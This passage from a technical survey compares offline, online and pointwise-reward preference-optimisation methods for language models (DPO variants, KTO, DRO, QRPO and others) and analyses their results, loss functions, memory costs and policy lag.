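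| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Yes | 41.2% | 0.16 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | Yes | 61.8% | 1.20 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | Yes | 72.7% | 1.71 |

DP3O closed half of the win-rate gap between DPO and the finished iterative run, and about a third of the reward gap. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but a difference of nearly five points remains. New answers, repeated rounds or both therefore produced an improvement that relabelling the old answers did not.

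d-DPO fits the margin to the learned reward difference with a squared error, so it is essentially REBEL on fixed pairs with a learned reward. It improved only slightly on DPO.

Giving the margin a finite target may have contributed to DP3O's gain, but it wasn't enough on its own, since two baselines that softened every label by the same amount scored below DPO. Results were also worse when the probabilities came from an implicit reward model instead of the explicit one.

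They also reversed some of the labels. With 30% reversed, DP3O had an average win rate of 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 45% reversed, which made the labels close to random, DP3O scored 39.9% and DPO 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. By then its answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time. Each round had used a bad reward model to choose the training pairs, and repeated rounds made the policy worse.

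Together with the last column of Sun and colleagues' table, this indicates that fresh answers help when the scorer rates them accurately, but can make training worse than a fixed dataset would when it doesn't.

### CroCo: online DPO that stayed near the baseline

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) studied DPO in several European languages and found no benefit from online sampling, even with a strong reward model. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 answers and a reward model scored them. *CROCO* then paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

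In a comparison on Danish tasks with the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the starting model by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more.

They suggest that online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's biases. Using an external reward model can't fully explain the result, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for chat and found a large benefit from online DPO. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

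First, the online runs generated only 16 answers per prompt, to save computation, while the offline data came from 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8. The offline method therefore had higher-scoring chosen answers to learn from.

The offline answers also came from the starting model itself, and the offline run was short, at about 310 updates (one pass through 20,000 prompts in batches of 64). Training changed only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed, a technique called LoRA, which may have limited how far the policy moved. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, answers up to 100 updates old were as useful as fresh ones, so fresher answers may have added little in CroCo.

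The third difference is that CroCo measured accuracy on tasks such as reading comprehension, factual knowledge and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The reward model scored the quality of answers to instructions, so a policy could earn much more reward without doing better on these tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a stronger mismatch when they ran online DPO on chat alone, which raised the AlpacaEval score but reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together reached 57.3% on Math500 and a higher AlpacaEval score than training on chat alone.

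CroCo's comparison is therefore weak evidence against online sampling. CroCo calls the result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method. The comparison does show that replacing a well-built dataset of the model's own answers with a less resource-intensive online procedure can fail to improve results.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, instead of its own. With all seven languages in the training data, the average gain over the starting model was about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for EuroLLM's own answers. They attribute the difference to whether the policy wrote the answers. A difference this small is hard to interpret, and aya-3B's answers may also have been worse.

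### OffSeeker: a strong agent without online training

A *deep research agent* is a language model that answers hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and combining what it finds over many steps. Training one online is expensive because every attempt involves real searches. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can build competitive agents without online training.

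The starting model was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task in a set, and another language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for offline DPO.

DPO raised the model's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where the score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. The text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so the gain is a difference of four questions.

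The comparison with online reinforcement learning relies on agents from other teams. The table gives some of the scores Zhou and colleagues report. BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart.

| Agent | Last stage of training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
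| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| WebSailor-32B | Online RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

OffSeeker scored slightly higher than WebSailor-32B on both browsing tests with a quarter of the parameters. This supports the claim that a strong agent doesn't require online training. But the comparison doesn't measure what online training would have added to OffSeeker, because the agents also differ in their base models, fine-tuning data, tools and size.

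The WebSailor-v2 rows come closer to that measurement because they compare the same agent before and after online reinforcement learning. The agent's score rose by 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on BrowseComp-ZH, much more than the 3.9 and 2.4 points that OffSeeker gained from offline DPO. But online training doesn't always bring such gains. DeepDive-9B, another agent in the comparison, fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and rose only from 5.6 to 6.3 on BrowseComp.

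OffSeeker's results also suggest that the demonstrations matter. Fine-tuning on 2,000 of its research sessions gave 19.7% on BrowseComp-ZH, and the full set raised this to 24.2%, a larger improvement than DPO then added. Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 50 steps, but mainly to measure costs. A direct test would start from the same fine-tuned model and compare offline DPO with a full GRPO run on the same tasks.

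### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons roughly by how well they isolate one cause, best first. Differences are in percentage points, except for Arena-Hard, where they are in benchmark points.

| Study | Signal | Source of the answers | Task | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Pairs in both runs | Starting model or current policy | Mathematics and chat | Online DPO ahead of offline DPO by 5.0 on Math500 and 17.0 on Arena-Hard |
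| Lanchantin and colleagues | Pairs (DPO) or scores (GRPO) | Current policy in both runs | Mathematics and chat | GRPO behind online DPO by 0.6 on Math500 and 0.6 on Arena-Hard |
| Sun and colleagues | The judge's scores in both runs | Starting model or current policy | Chat | Online ahead by 2.4 to 17.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | The judge's scores offline, learned scores online | Starting model or current policy | Chat | Online behind by 2.8 to 24.2 |
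| REBEL's developers | Pairs (DPO) or reward differences (REBEL) | The same fixed pairs | Chat | REBEL ahead by 3.4 on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on Arena-Hard |
| REBEL's developers | Pairs (iterative DPO) or reward differences (REBEL) | Current policy in both runs | Summarisation | REBEL ahead by 7.1 to 7.9 |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai | Pairs in both runs | Fixed dataset or new answers over three rounds | Dialogue | Iterative DPO ahead of DPO by 9.4, and of DP3O by 4.7 |
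| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott | Pairs in both runs | Best of 64 from the starting model or best of 16 from the current policy | Danish language tests | Offline ahead by about 0.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pairs (OffSeeker) or scores (other teams' agents) | Fixed dataset or live web sessions | Web research | OffSeeker ahead of WebSailor-32B by 1.1 and behind WebExplorer-8B by 5.2 on BrowseComp-ZH |

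## Offline methods that use pointwise rewards

None of the experiments in the last section trained a policy offline on single scored answers, so they don't show whether scores help when the answers were collected before training. Single scored answers are easy to collect. Richemond and colleagues point out that chatbot users can leave a thumbs up or down on one answer, while developers usually have to pay raters to compare two, and the comparisons get harder as the answers improve. Test suites also score one program at a time.

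The obstacle is β log Z(x), which must be subtracted from an answer's reward to get the target for β times the answer's log-ratio. KTO replaces this term with one reference point for a whole batch of prompts, DRO trains a network to predict it, and QRPO changes the reward so that the term is known in advance.

### KTO: one reference point for a batch

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It borrows from prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO applies the idea to β times an answer's log-ratio, the same quantity that DPO uses as its implied reward. Leaving out optional weights, the loss is

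good answer: 1 − σ( β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − z )

bad answer: 1 − σ( z − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

The reference point z is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, estimated across the batch. Training pushes good answers above z and bad answers below it.

Because KTO shares z between prompts, it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. With rewards of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and β = 1, the optimal policy makes a good answer 2.3 times as likely on the hard prompt but only 7% more likely on the easy one. At the start of training, KTO gives good answers to both prompts the same weight.

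Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming that Z(x) is the same for every prompt in the batch, while Matrenok and colleagues say it drops Z(x) and optimises a different objective based on human utility. On either reading, there is no reason to expect KTO to reach the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. KTO also needs a cut-off to turn graded scores into labels, so a program that passes 95% of its tests and one that passes 60% get the same label if both are above the cut-off.

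### DRO: a network that predicts β log Z(x)

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) keeps the squared error from the derivation of the optimal policy and replaces the unknown term with a trainable function V(x):

L_DRO = ½ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )²

averaged over a dataset of prompts, answers and rewards. Richemond and colleagues write τ for β. They prove that the optimal policy, together with V(x) = β log Z(x), gives a loss of zero. They also prove that no other combination does, provided that the dataset's distribution gives a positive probability to exactly the answers that the reference policy can produce.

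Uniqueness holds because zero loss requires every answer's probability to equal π_ref × exp((r − V)/β), and these probabilities sum to one only if V = β log Z(x). In the three-answer example with β = 1, V is therefore 0.550. If V were 0.3, the probabilities would add up to 1.28.

The argument fails if the dataset omits some answers. If it contains only A and B, the loss is also zero at V = 1.20, where the policy writes C, the worst answer, half the time. No real dataset covers every possible text, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

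The number of answers per prompt matters too. If V could take any value for each prompt separately, the policy would learn nothing from a dataset with one answer per prompt, because setting V equal to that answer's reward would bring the loss to zero. With two answers per prompt, the best V would be midway between the values that would bring each answer's loss to zero, and the remaining loss would be exactly one eighth of the REBEL loss. DRO can therefore learn things that REBEL does not, but only because V is a network that has to predict a value from the text of the prompt. V can learn from other prompts that a certain kind of question usually gets low scores, so DRO can treat a middling score on such a question as good.

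Errors in V affect the policy because the answers come from a fixed dataset. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in an answer's log probability by 2/β times the largest value, over all answers, of

| (error in V) × (1 − π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) |

where μ is the distribution that produced the dataset and π is the trained policy. The second factor is zero when the policy and the dataset produce an answer equally often, in line with the earlier result that a wrong baseline does no systematic harm on the policy's own answers. It is large for answers that the policy writes much more often than the dataset does. The 2/β in front means that a small β magnifies any error in V.

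### How DRO compared with KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested a version called DRO-V on UltraFeedback with two T5 models. T5 is an older family of language models that use one part of the network to process the prompt and another to write the answer. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged which of two answers was more helpful.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
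| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO-V beat KTO at both model sizes, though by less with the larger model. KTO's results use the best of three β values, while DRO-V kept a default of 1. KTO did best at 5, the highest value tried, so a higher β might have improved it further.

DRO-V and KTO differed in their training signal as well as in how they treated Z(x). DRO-V learned from numerical rewards, whereas KTO learned only whether each reward was above its batch average. That average mixes easy and hard prompts, so a poor answer to an easy prompt could count as good.

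Another experiment changes only V. In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO-V beat the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate values and 72.1% with one value shared across the batch. Separate values added 4.5 points, while the gap between DRO-V and KTO in the full runs was 11.4 points. The richer signal probably accounts for part of that gap.

The separate value network is also DRO's main drawback. When the policy and V shared one network, the win rate dropped from 76.6% to 55.5%. Matrenok and colleagues argue that training two functions together gives up the simplicity and stability that make methods like DPO attractive. They left DRO out of their experiments for this reason and because it had no open implementation.

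### QRPO: a reward with a known partition function

Z(x) depends only on the distribution of the reference policy's rewards, so it can be calculated exactly if that distribution is known. In quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its rank among the reference policy's rewards for the same prompt. These ranks have the same known distribution for every prompt.

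The method works as follows:

1. Before training, sample several answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. For each answer in the training data, find the share of those reference answers that score no higher. This share is the *quantile reward*, R_q(x, y).
3. Train the policy on the quantile reward with a squared error, one answer at a time.

If an answer scores at least as high as 18 of 20 reference answers, its quantile reward is 0.9. With unlimited reference answers and no ties, the quantile reward of a new answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of how the original rewards are distributed. For example, it has a 30% chance of being 0.3 or less, because this happens when the answer is among the lowest-scoring 30% of the policy's answers.

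Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's answers, so for a uniform reward it is

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1 this is about 2,203 for every prompt. The loss is then

L_QRPO = ( R_q(x, y) − β log Z_q − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )²

and every term in it can be computed from one training answer and the stored reference scores. For small β, Matrenok and colleagues use β log β + 1 in place of β log Z_q, which is almost identical and avoids computing a huge exponential.

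A rank is far easier to estimate than Z(x) for the original reward. With n reference answers, the estimate of a true quantile q has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 0.095 for q = 0.9 and n = 10. But the policy's target divides this error by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.095 changes the target log-ratio by 0.95, which makes the answer's target probability too high or too low by a factor of 2.6.

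### Which answers gain probability

Every log-ratio is zero when training starts, so an answer's target is above its starting point only if its quantile reward exceeds β log Z_q. The table gives this threshold and the largest factor, about 1/β, by which the optimal policy raises any answer's probability.

| β | Threshold | Reference answers that should gain | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | Top 23% | 10 times |
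| 0.01 | 0.954 | Top 5% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | Top 0.7% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | Top 0.2% | 3,300 times |

At β = 0.1, an answer at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely, and one at the median about a fifteenth as likely. The resulting policy is close to sampling 1/β + 1 answers, 11 in this case, and keeping the one with the highest score.

When the training answers come from the reference policy, their average log probability should fall at any β, because the optimal policy makes most of them less likely and a few much more likely. Matrenok and colleagues observed this drop at every β they tested.

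### What the quantile reward leaves out

QRPO's loss needs only one answer, but its reward still compares that answer with others to the same prompt. The quantile depends on how many reference answers scored lower, not on how much lower they scored. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a model trained with QRPO, considers this an advantage because human rankings or another model's judgements can replace numerical scores. It therefore describes QRPO's input as a ranking over reference answers.

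A drawback of QRPO is that it treats prompts with large and small differences in answer quality the same way. Suppose all the reference answers to a prompt have rewards within 0.01 of one another. At β = 0.1, the original objective would raise the best answer's probability by about 10% at most, but QRPO's target for that answer is still ten times its starting probability. If the small differences come from errors in the reward model, QRPO trains on those errors, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation.

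In the opposite case, QRPO can raise the probability of an excellent answer too little. Suppose one answer in a million to a prompt has a reward of 2 and the rest have rewards very close to 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the original objective would give the excellent answer more than 99% of the time. QRPO's target would make it only ten times as likely, or one in 100,000. This smaller increase is useful when the high score is a mistake.

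Matrenok and colleagues present the plain quantile as one choice among many. Developers can apply any function f to it, and the partition function becomes

Z = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt

which a computer can evaluate once for each β, provided it is finite. For instance, f can turn the uniform distribution back into a normal one, so that exceptional answers again stand out from merely good ones. But a single f for all prompts can't restore the difference between a prompt whose answers vary widely and one whose answers are nearly equal. The choice also matters less than it may seem, since the researchers prove that, as β shrinks, a broad class of bounded, increasing functions leads to almost the same optimal policy. In early experiments, f(t) = log t did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

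Pass/fail rewards cause a different difficulty because most scores are tied. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer has a quantile reward of 1 and an incorrect one has 1 − p. On a problem solved 5% of the time, the two rewards are only 0.05 apart. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for these quantile rewards solves the problem 8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original rewards of 1 and 0. The plain quantile reward therefore separates correct from incorrect answers least on hard problems, where a correct answer is most informative. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for Z when rewards take only a few values, but leave testing it to future work.

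### Results on chat

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 were for chat, using two starting models, two datasets, six ways of preparing the data and nine combinations of learning rate and β. The other nine were for code.

The starting models were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, both fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Magpie-Air dataset contains answers from a stronger model than either, while UltraFeedback's answers are lower in quality. The six data settings used either the dataset's own answers or new ones from the starting model, with or without first fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores and nearly all the labels for DPO and SimPO, and the researchers also used it to pick each method's best model on a validation set.

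The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

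QRPO beat SimPO by 1.4 and 2.8 points with the Llama model, and beat DPO by more. With Mistral it had no clear lead. It was 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on Magpie-Air and tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, it trailed both methods on Magpie-Air and trailed DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO's Mistral models also had slightly higher average ArmoRM scores than QRPO's on both datasets.

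The researchers trained each configuration once because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Their error bars cover variation in the sampled answers but not between training runs, so a lead of one or two points could disappear if they retrained the models.

SimPO beat REBEL in all four columns, even though it learned from less information. SimPO used only the preference labels, while REBEL also used the size of each reward gap.

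QRPO used less information here than its description suggests. On Magpie-Air, each prompt had one reference answer, so the quantile reward was 1 if the training answer scored at least as high and 0 if it didn't. This reward carries the same information as a preference label, but the loss uses it to raise or lower the probability of one answer at a time. UltraFeedback had three reference answers per prompt. At the values of β selected for all four chat models, an answer's target was above its starting point only if the answer scored at least as high as every reference answer.

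These results therefore support QRPO's loss more than the value of absolute scores. In a separate test on Magpie-Air, using more reference answers steadily improved results when the starting model had written the training answers. It made little difference when a stronger model had written them, because such answers outscore most reference answers however many there are.

### Results on LeetCode

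Code is a better test of pointwise rewards because the share of tests a program passes is a meaningful score without comparison to another program. Matrenok and colleagues used 2,641 programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. They fine-tuned the Llama model on correct solutions, then sampled 20 programs per problem and randomly split them into ten pairs. QRPO used the 20 scores to compute quantiles.

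| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

The paper attributes QRPO's lead to the absolute reward signal, which the other methods lose by converting scores to preferences. But REBEL doesn't make that conversion, so it should have come between DPO and QRPO if lost information explained the ranking. It finished four points behind DPO, which suggests that the shape of its loss or how well it was tuned mattered more.

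QRPO's lead over DPO is also uncertain. On the validation problems, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. The test set had only about 110 problems, so a 2.5-point lead is equivalent to fewer than three problems changing from complete failure to complete success.

The details of the run suggest that absolute pass rates mattered little. QRPO did best at β = 0.01, where the threshold is 0.954. The second-best of the 20 reference programs has a quantile reward of 0.95, just below that threshold. Training therefore raised the target only for the best program, or for several if they tied for best, regardless of whether the top pass rate was 95% or 10%.

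Ties can also make the formula raise the probability of failed programs. If all 20 programs fail every test, none scores lower than the others, so each gets a quantile reward of 1 and a target probability 100 times its starting value. The formula assumes continuous rewards, and pass rates are only approximately continuous. Skipping prompts with uniform scores, as DAPO does for GRPO, would avoid the problem.

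### Length bias

Models trained on preferences often write longer answers because raters and reward models tend to favour length. Matrenok and colleagues checked each trained model for this bias. For every test prompt, they compared the length of the model's answer with the lengths of the reference answers, then measured how strongly this relative length correlated with the answer's implied reward.

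For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implied rewards under DPO and SimPO but not noticeably under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO is designed to counter length bias, and its answers were shorter on average than DPO's, but their length correlated just as strongly with implied reward.

They suggest that the difference comes from the training signal. ArmoRM's developers trained it to resist length bias, and QRPO and REBEL use its scores directly, while DPO and SimPO use only which answer scored higher. This explanation fits REBEL's low length bias, which also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on pointwise learning. It fits QRPO less well, because the QRPO model in this comparison had one reference answer per prompt, which made its training signal as coarse as a preference label. Something else in the loss or the training settings must explain at least part of QRPO's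 result.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out long answers either. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it. The correction raised the win rates of the DPO, SimPO and REBEL models on that dataset by less than eight points each. QRPO's much higher uncorrected score is probably due in large part to length.

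### Good answers can still lose probability

One argument for pointwise targets is that they prevent likelihood displacement. Matrenok and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset where chosen answers had an average quantile reward of 0.91 and rejected answers had 0.45.

At β = 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, after a brief fall in both. This matches the targets, since the threshold of 0.77 lies between the two averages. At β = 0.01 and below, both kinds of answer became less likely. The loss was again working as intended, since the threshold of 0.954 is above the average for chosen answers.

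However, the best chat results came from the range of β where most answers lose probability. For both models trained on Magpie-Air, the selected β was 0.0003, the lowest value in the search. At that setting, an answer that scores below its only reference answer has a target log-ratio of about −3,300. No training run will reach that target, so the loss keeps lowering the answer's probability, much as DPO does with a rejected answer.

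Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that this regime doesn't explicitly control where the lost probability goes. The regime depends on the model generalising from bad answers to better ones it hasn't seen. In their runs with small β, models improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. They consider the approach risky for models that must handle many tasks, and recommend a larger β with several rounds of training, each on new answers from the latest model. Using new answers in each round would make QRPO semi-online.

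Even exact targets leave much of the policy undetermined. In the three-answer example, fixing the probabilities of A and B also fixes that of C, the only answer left. A real prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers. If the two in the dataset each have a probability of 10^−100, setting both correctly barely constrains how the policy divides the remaining probability. Pointwise targets can stop a particular good answer from losing probability, but they provide no information about bad answers that are missing from the data.

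### The missing comparison with PPO and GRPO

Matrenok and colleagues didn't train any models with PPO or GRPO, and they list the comparison as an open question. They also tested QRPO only with answers collected before training, so their experiments compare it with other offline methods but don't measure how much of the gap to online training it closes. They didn't test KTO or DRO either, so there is no direct comparison of the three offline methods that use pointwise rewards.

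Judging by the mathematics, the source of the data probably matters more than the choice between these losses. If QRPO trains on answers newly sampled from the current policy, its update becomes a policy gradient with the quantile reward, a KL penalty and a constant baseline of β log Z_q. This baseline is the average penalised reward of the optimal policy, so it is too high at first. At β = 0.1 it is 0.77, while the starting policy's average quantile reward is 0.5. PPO and GRPO use a baseline that follows the current policy, which should make their updates less noisy early in training.

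QRPO's reward also becomes less informative as the policy improves. The reference answers stay the same, so almost every answer from a much better policy will outscore all of them. Most quantile rewards are then close to 1, and the differences between good answers disappear from the reward. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds, which again requires new samples.

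### QRPO in the Apertus models

Swiss research institutions tried QRPO at a larger scale when developing Apertus, a family of open models. *Apertus* reports that QRPO and DPO gave similar results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and that QRPO did better for the 70-billion-parameter model. The developers chose a version of QRPO that adjusts for answer length.

This evidence is useful because it comes from a full training pipeline and a model almost nine times the size of those in the original experiments. However, it isn't independent, because EPFL, where Matrenok and colleagues developed QRPO, also helped build Apertus.

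*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different recipe for the next generation of these models, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and then DPO. The DPO stage uses online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and both offline and online pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model then goes through self-distillation, learning from its own outputs, to align it with a published charter of values. The largest known user of QRPO has therefore gone back to pairs for preference alignment and added online training for verifiable rewards. This doesn't show that QRPO performed worse, because developers change recipes for many reasons.

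### Other ways to learn from old scored answers

A*-PO, short for policy optimisation via optimal advantage regression, uses the original reward. An answer's optimal advantage is its reward minus β log Z(x), the same target that DRO and QRPO start from. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes A*-PO as solving the KL-regularised objective with two stages of regression, without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The second stage was originally online, but the paper makes it offline to compare A*-PO with other offline methods on reasoning tasks.

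Estimating β log Z(x) for the original reward is most practical with pass/fail checks, where it requires only the reference policy's success rate. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, 100 samples will usually put the estimated rate between 20% and 40%. At β = 0.1, the resulting error in β log Z(x) is at most about 0.04, which is small compared with the reward difference of 1 between a correct and an incorrect answer. This approach therefore suits reasoning tasks with exact checks, except on the hardest problems.

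TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE) is a policy improvement method that avoids Z(x). It corrects for answers having come from an older policy by using the ratio of the whole answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. TOPR truncates this ratio, which reduces noise but means the update no longer exactly matches the true gradient. Matrenok and colleagues cite TOPR as a promising alternative to fitting the optimal policy but do not test it.

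## Cost, stability and reward over-optimisation

PPO training keeps at least four models in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the policy, the frozen reference policy, the critic and the reward model. GRPO has no critic, and with a verifiable reward it needs no reward model either. DPO needs only the policy and the reference.

### Memory for a model with 8 billion parameters

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB, so the weights of PPO's four models take 64 GB if they are all the same size. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes for each parameter trained with the widely used Adam optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. Each model being trained therefore takes 128 GB, while each frozen model takes 16 GB.

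| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Weights alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 64 GB | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 48 GB | 160 GB |
| GRPO with an exact check | Policy | Reference | 32 GB | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 32 GB | 144 GB |

GRPO with an exact check needs no more memory for its models than DPO. Without the reference model in memory, each total falls to 128 GB. GRPO can remove it by dropping the KL penalty, and DPO can remove it by storing the reference model's log probabilities for the dataset before training, much as QRPO computes its reference scores in advance.

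These totals leave out the memory needed to process text, which can determine whether a run fits in memory. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes PPO on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB each. The implementation still moved the reference policy and reward model to the computer's main memory. It split the gradients and optimiser data between the GPUs but kept all the weights on each one. By *ZeRO*'s accounting, four sets of weights would take 55 GB per GPU and the split data another 24 GB, leaving almost no memory for processing text.

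Generation also needs memory to cache intermediate results for every token so far. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 131 kB per token, so an answer of 16,000 tokens needs 2.1 GB. Generating 64 such answers at once takes 134 GB, slightly more memory than training the policy. If separate GPUs generate the answers, they need their own copy of the weights.

### Time spent generating answers

Online training also takes much longer, largely because the model has to generate answers during training. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 32 billion parameters using GRPO and answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Generation took 91% of the time for mathematics and 84% for code. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

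Generation takes up a smaller share of each training step when answers are short. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on a workload based on production traffic and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *DORA* (2026), a paper on large-scale training software, gives a usual range of 50–80%. At 49%, a training step lasts about twice as long as it would without generation, and at 91% it lasts about 11 times as long.

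Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network. An update can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Differences in length add to the delay, since a synchronous system waits for the longest answer in the batch before it updates the policy. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. The average answer also grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so later steps required more computation.

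Offline training also requires generating answers when developers build the pairs from the model's own output. For CroCo, Zhang and colleagues generated 1.28 million answers per language, but they could do this in advance and use the same answers for both DPO and a fine-tuning baseline. With online training, the developer has to generate new answers for every β or learning rate they try.

RhymeRL, a system by He and colleagues, speeds up online generation by using pieces of earlier answers as drafts. Clipping keeps each update small, so a model's answer to a prompt closely resembles its answer from the previous pass through the data. The current model checks many drafted tokens in one pass and keeps only those that are consistent with its own probabilities, so the result is still a sample from the current policy. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast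 as with existing systems.

### The delay between sampling and updating

Asynchronous systems save time by generating answers while the trainer updates the policy, but this introduces *policy lag*, the number of updates between the version that wrote an answer and the version trained on it. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) divide this lag into lag from writing and lag from waiting in a queue. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the rest, and the trainer uses the answer to update version 15. The average lag is 4 updates, 1 from writing and 3 from waiting.

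In Li and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, allowing more lag slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO on mathematics worked as well with answers up to 100 updates old as with fresh ones. One possible reason is that DPO's formula holds for answers from any source, whereas a policy gradient assumes answers from the current policy. But the two results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues looked at the speed of learning in the first 400 steps and Lanchantin and colleagues at final accuracy.

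Developers can limit the lag or adapt the loss to it. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL, a fully asynchronous system, does both. AReaL limits new generation requests so that answers don't become too old. When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished answers and continues them with those weights. It also uses a modified loss called *decoupled PPO*.

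Standard PPO clips the change in a token's probability since the token was sampled. If that probability was 0.10 and updates on other answers have since raised it to 0.14, the ratio is 1.4. With ε = 0.2, this exceeds the limit of 1.2, so a positive advantage has no effect. Decoupled PPO measures the change from a recent version of the policy instead. If that version gives the token a probability of 0.14, the upper limit on the probability becomes 1.2 × 0.14 = 0.168. The loss still corrects for the answer having been sampled from an older policy by giving this token a weight of 0.14/0.10 = 1.4.

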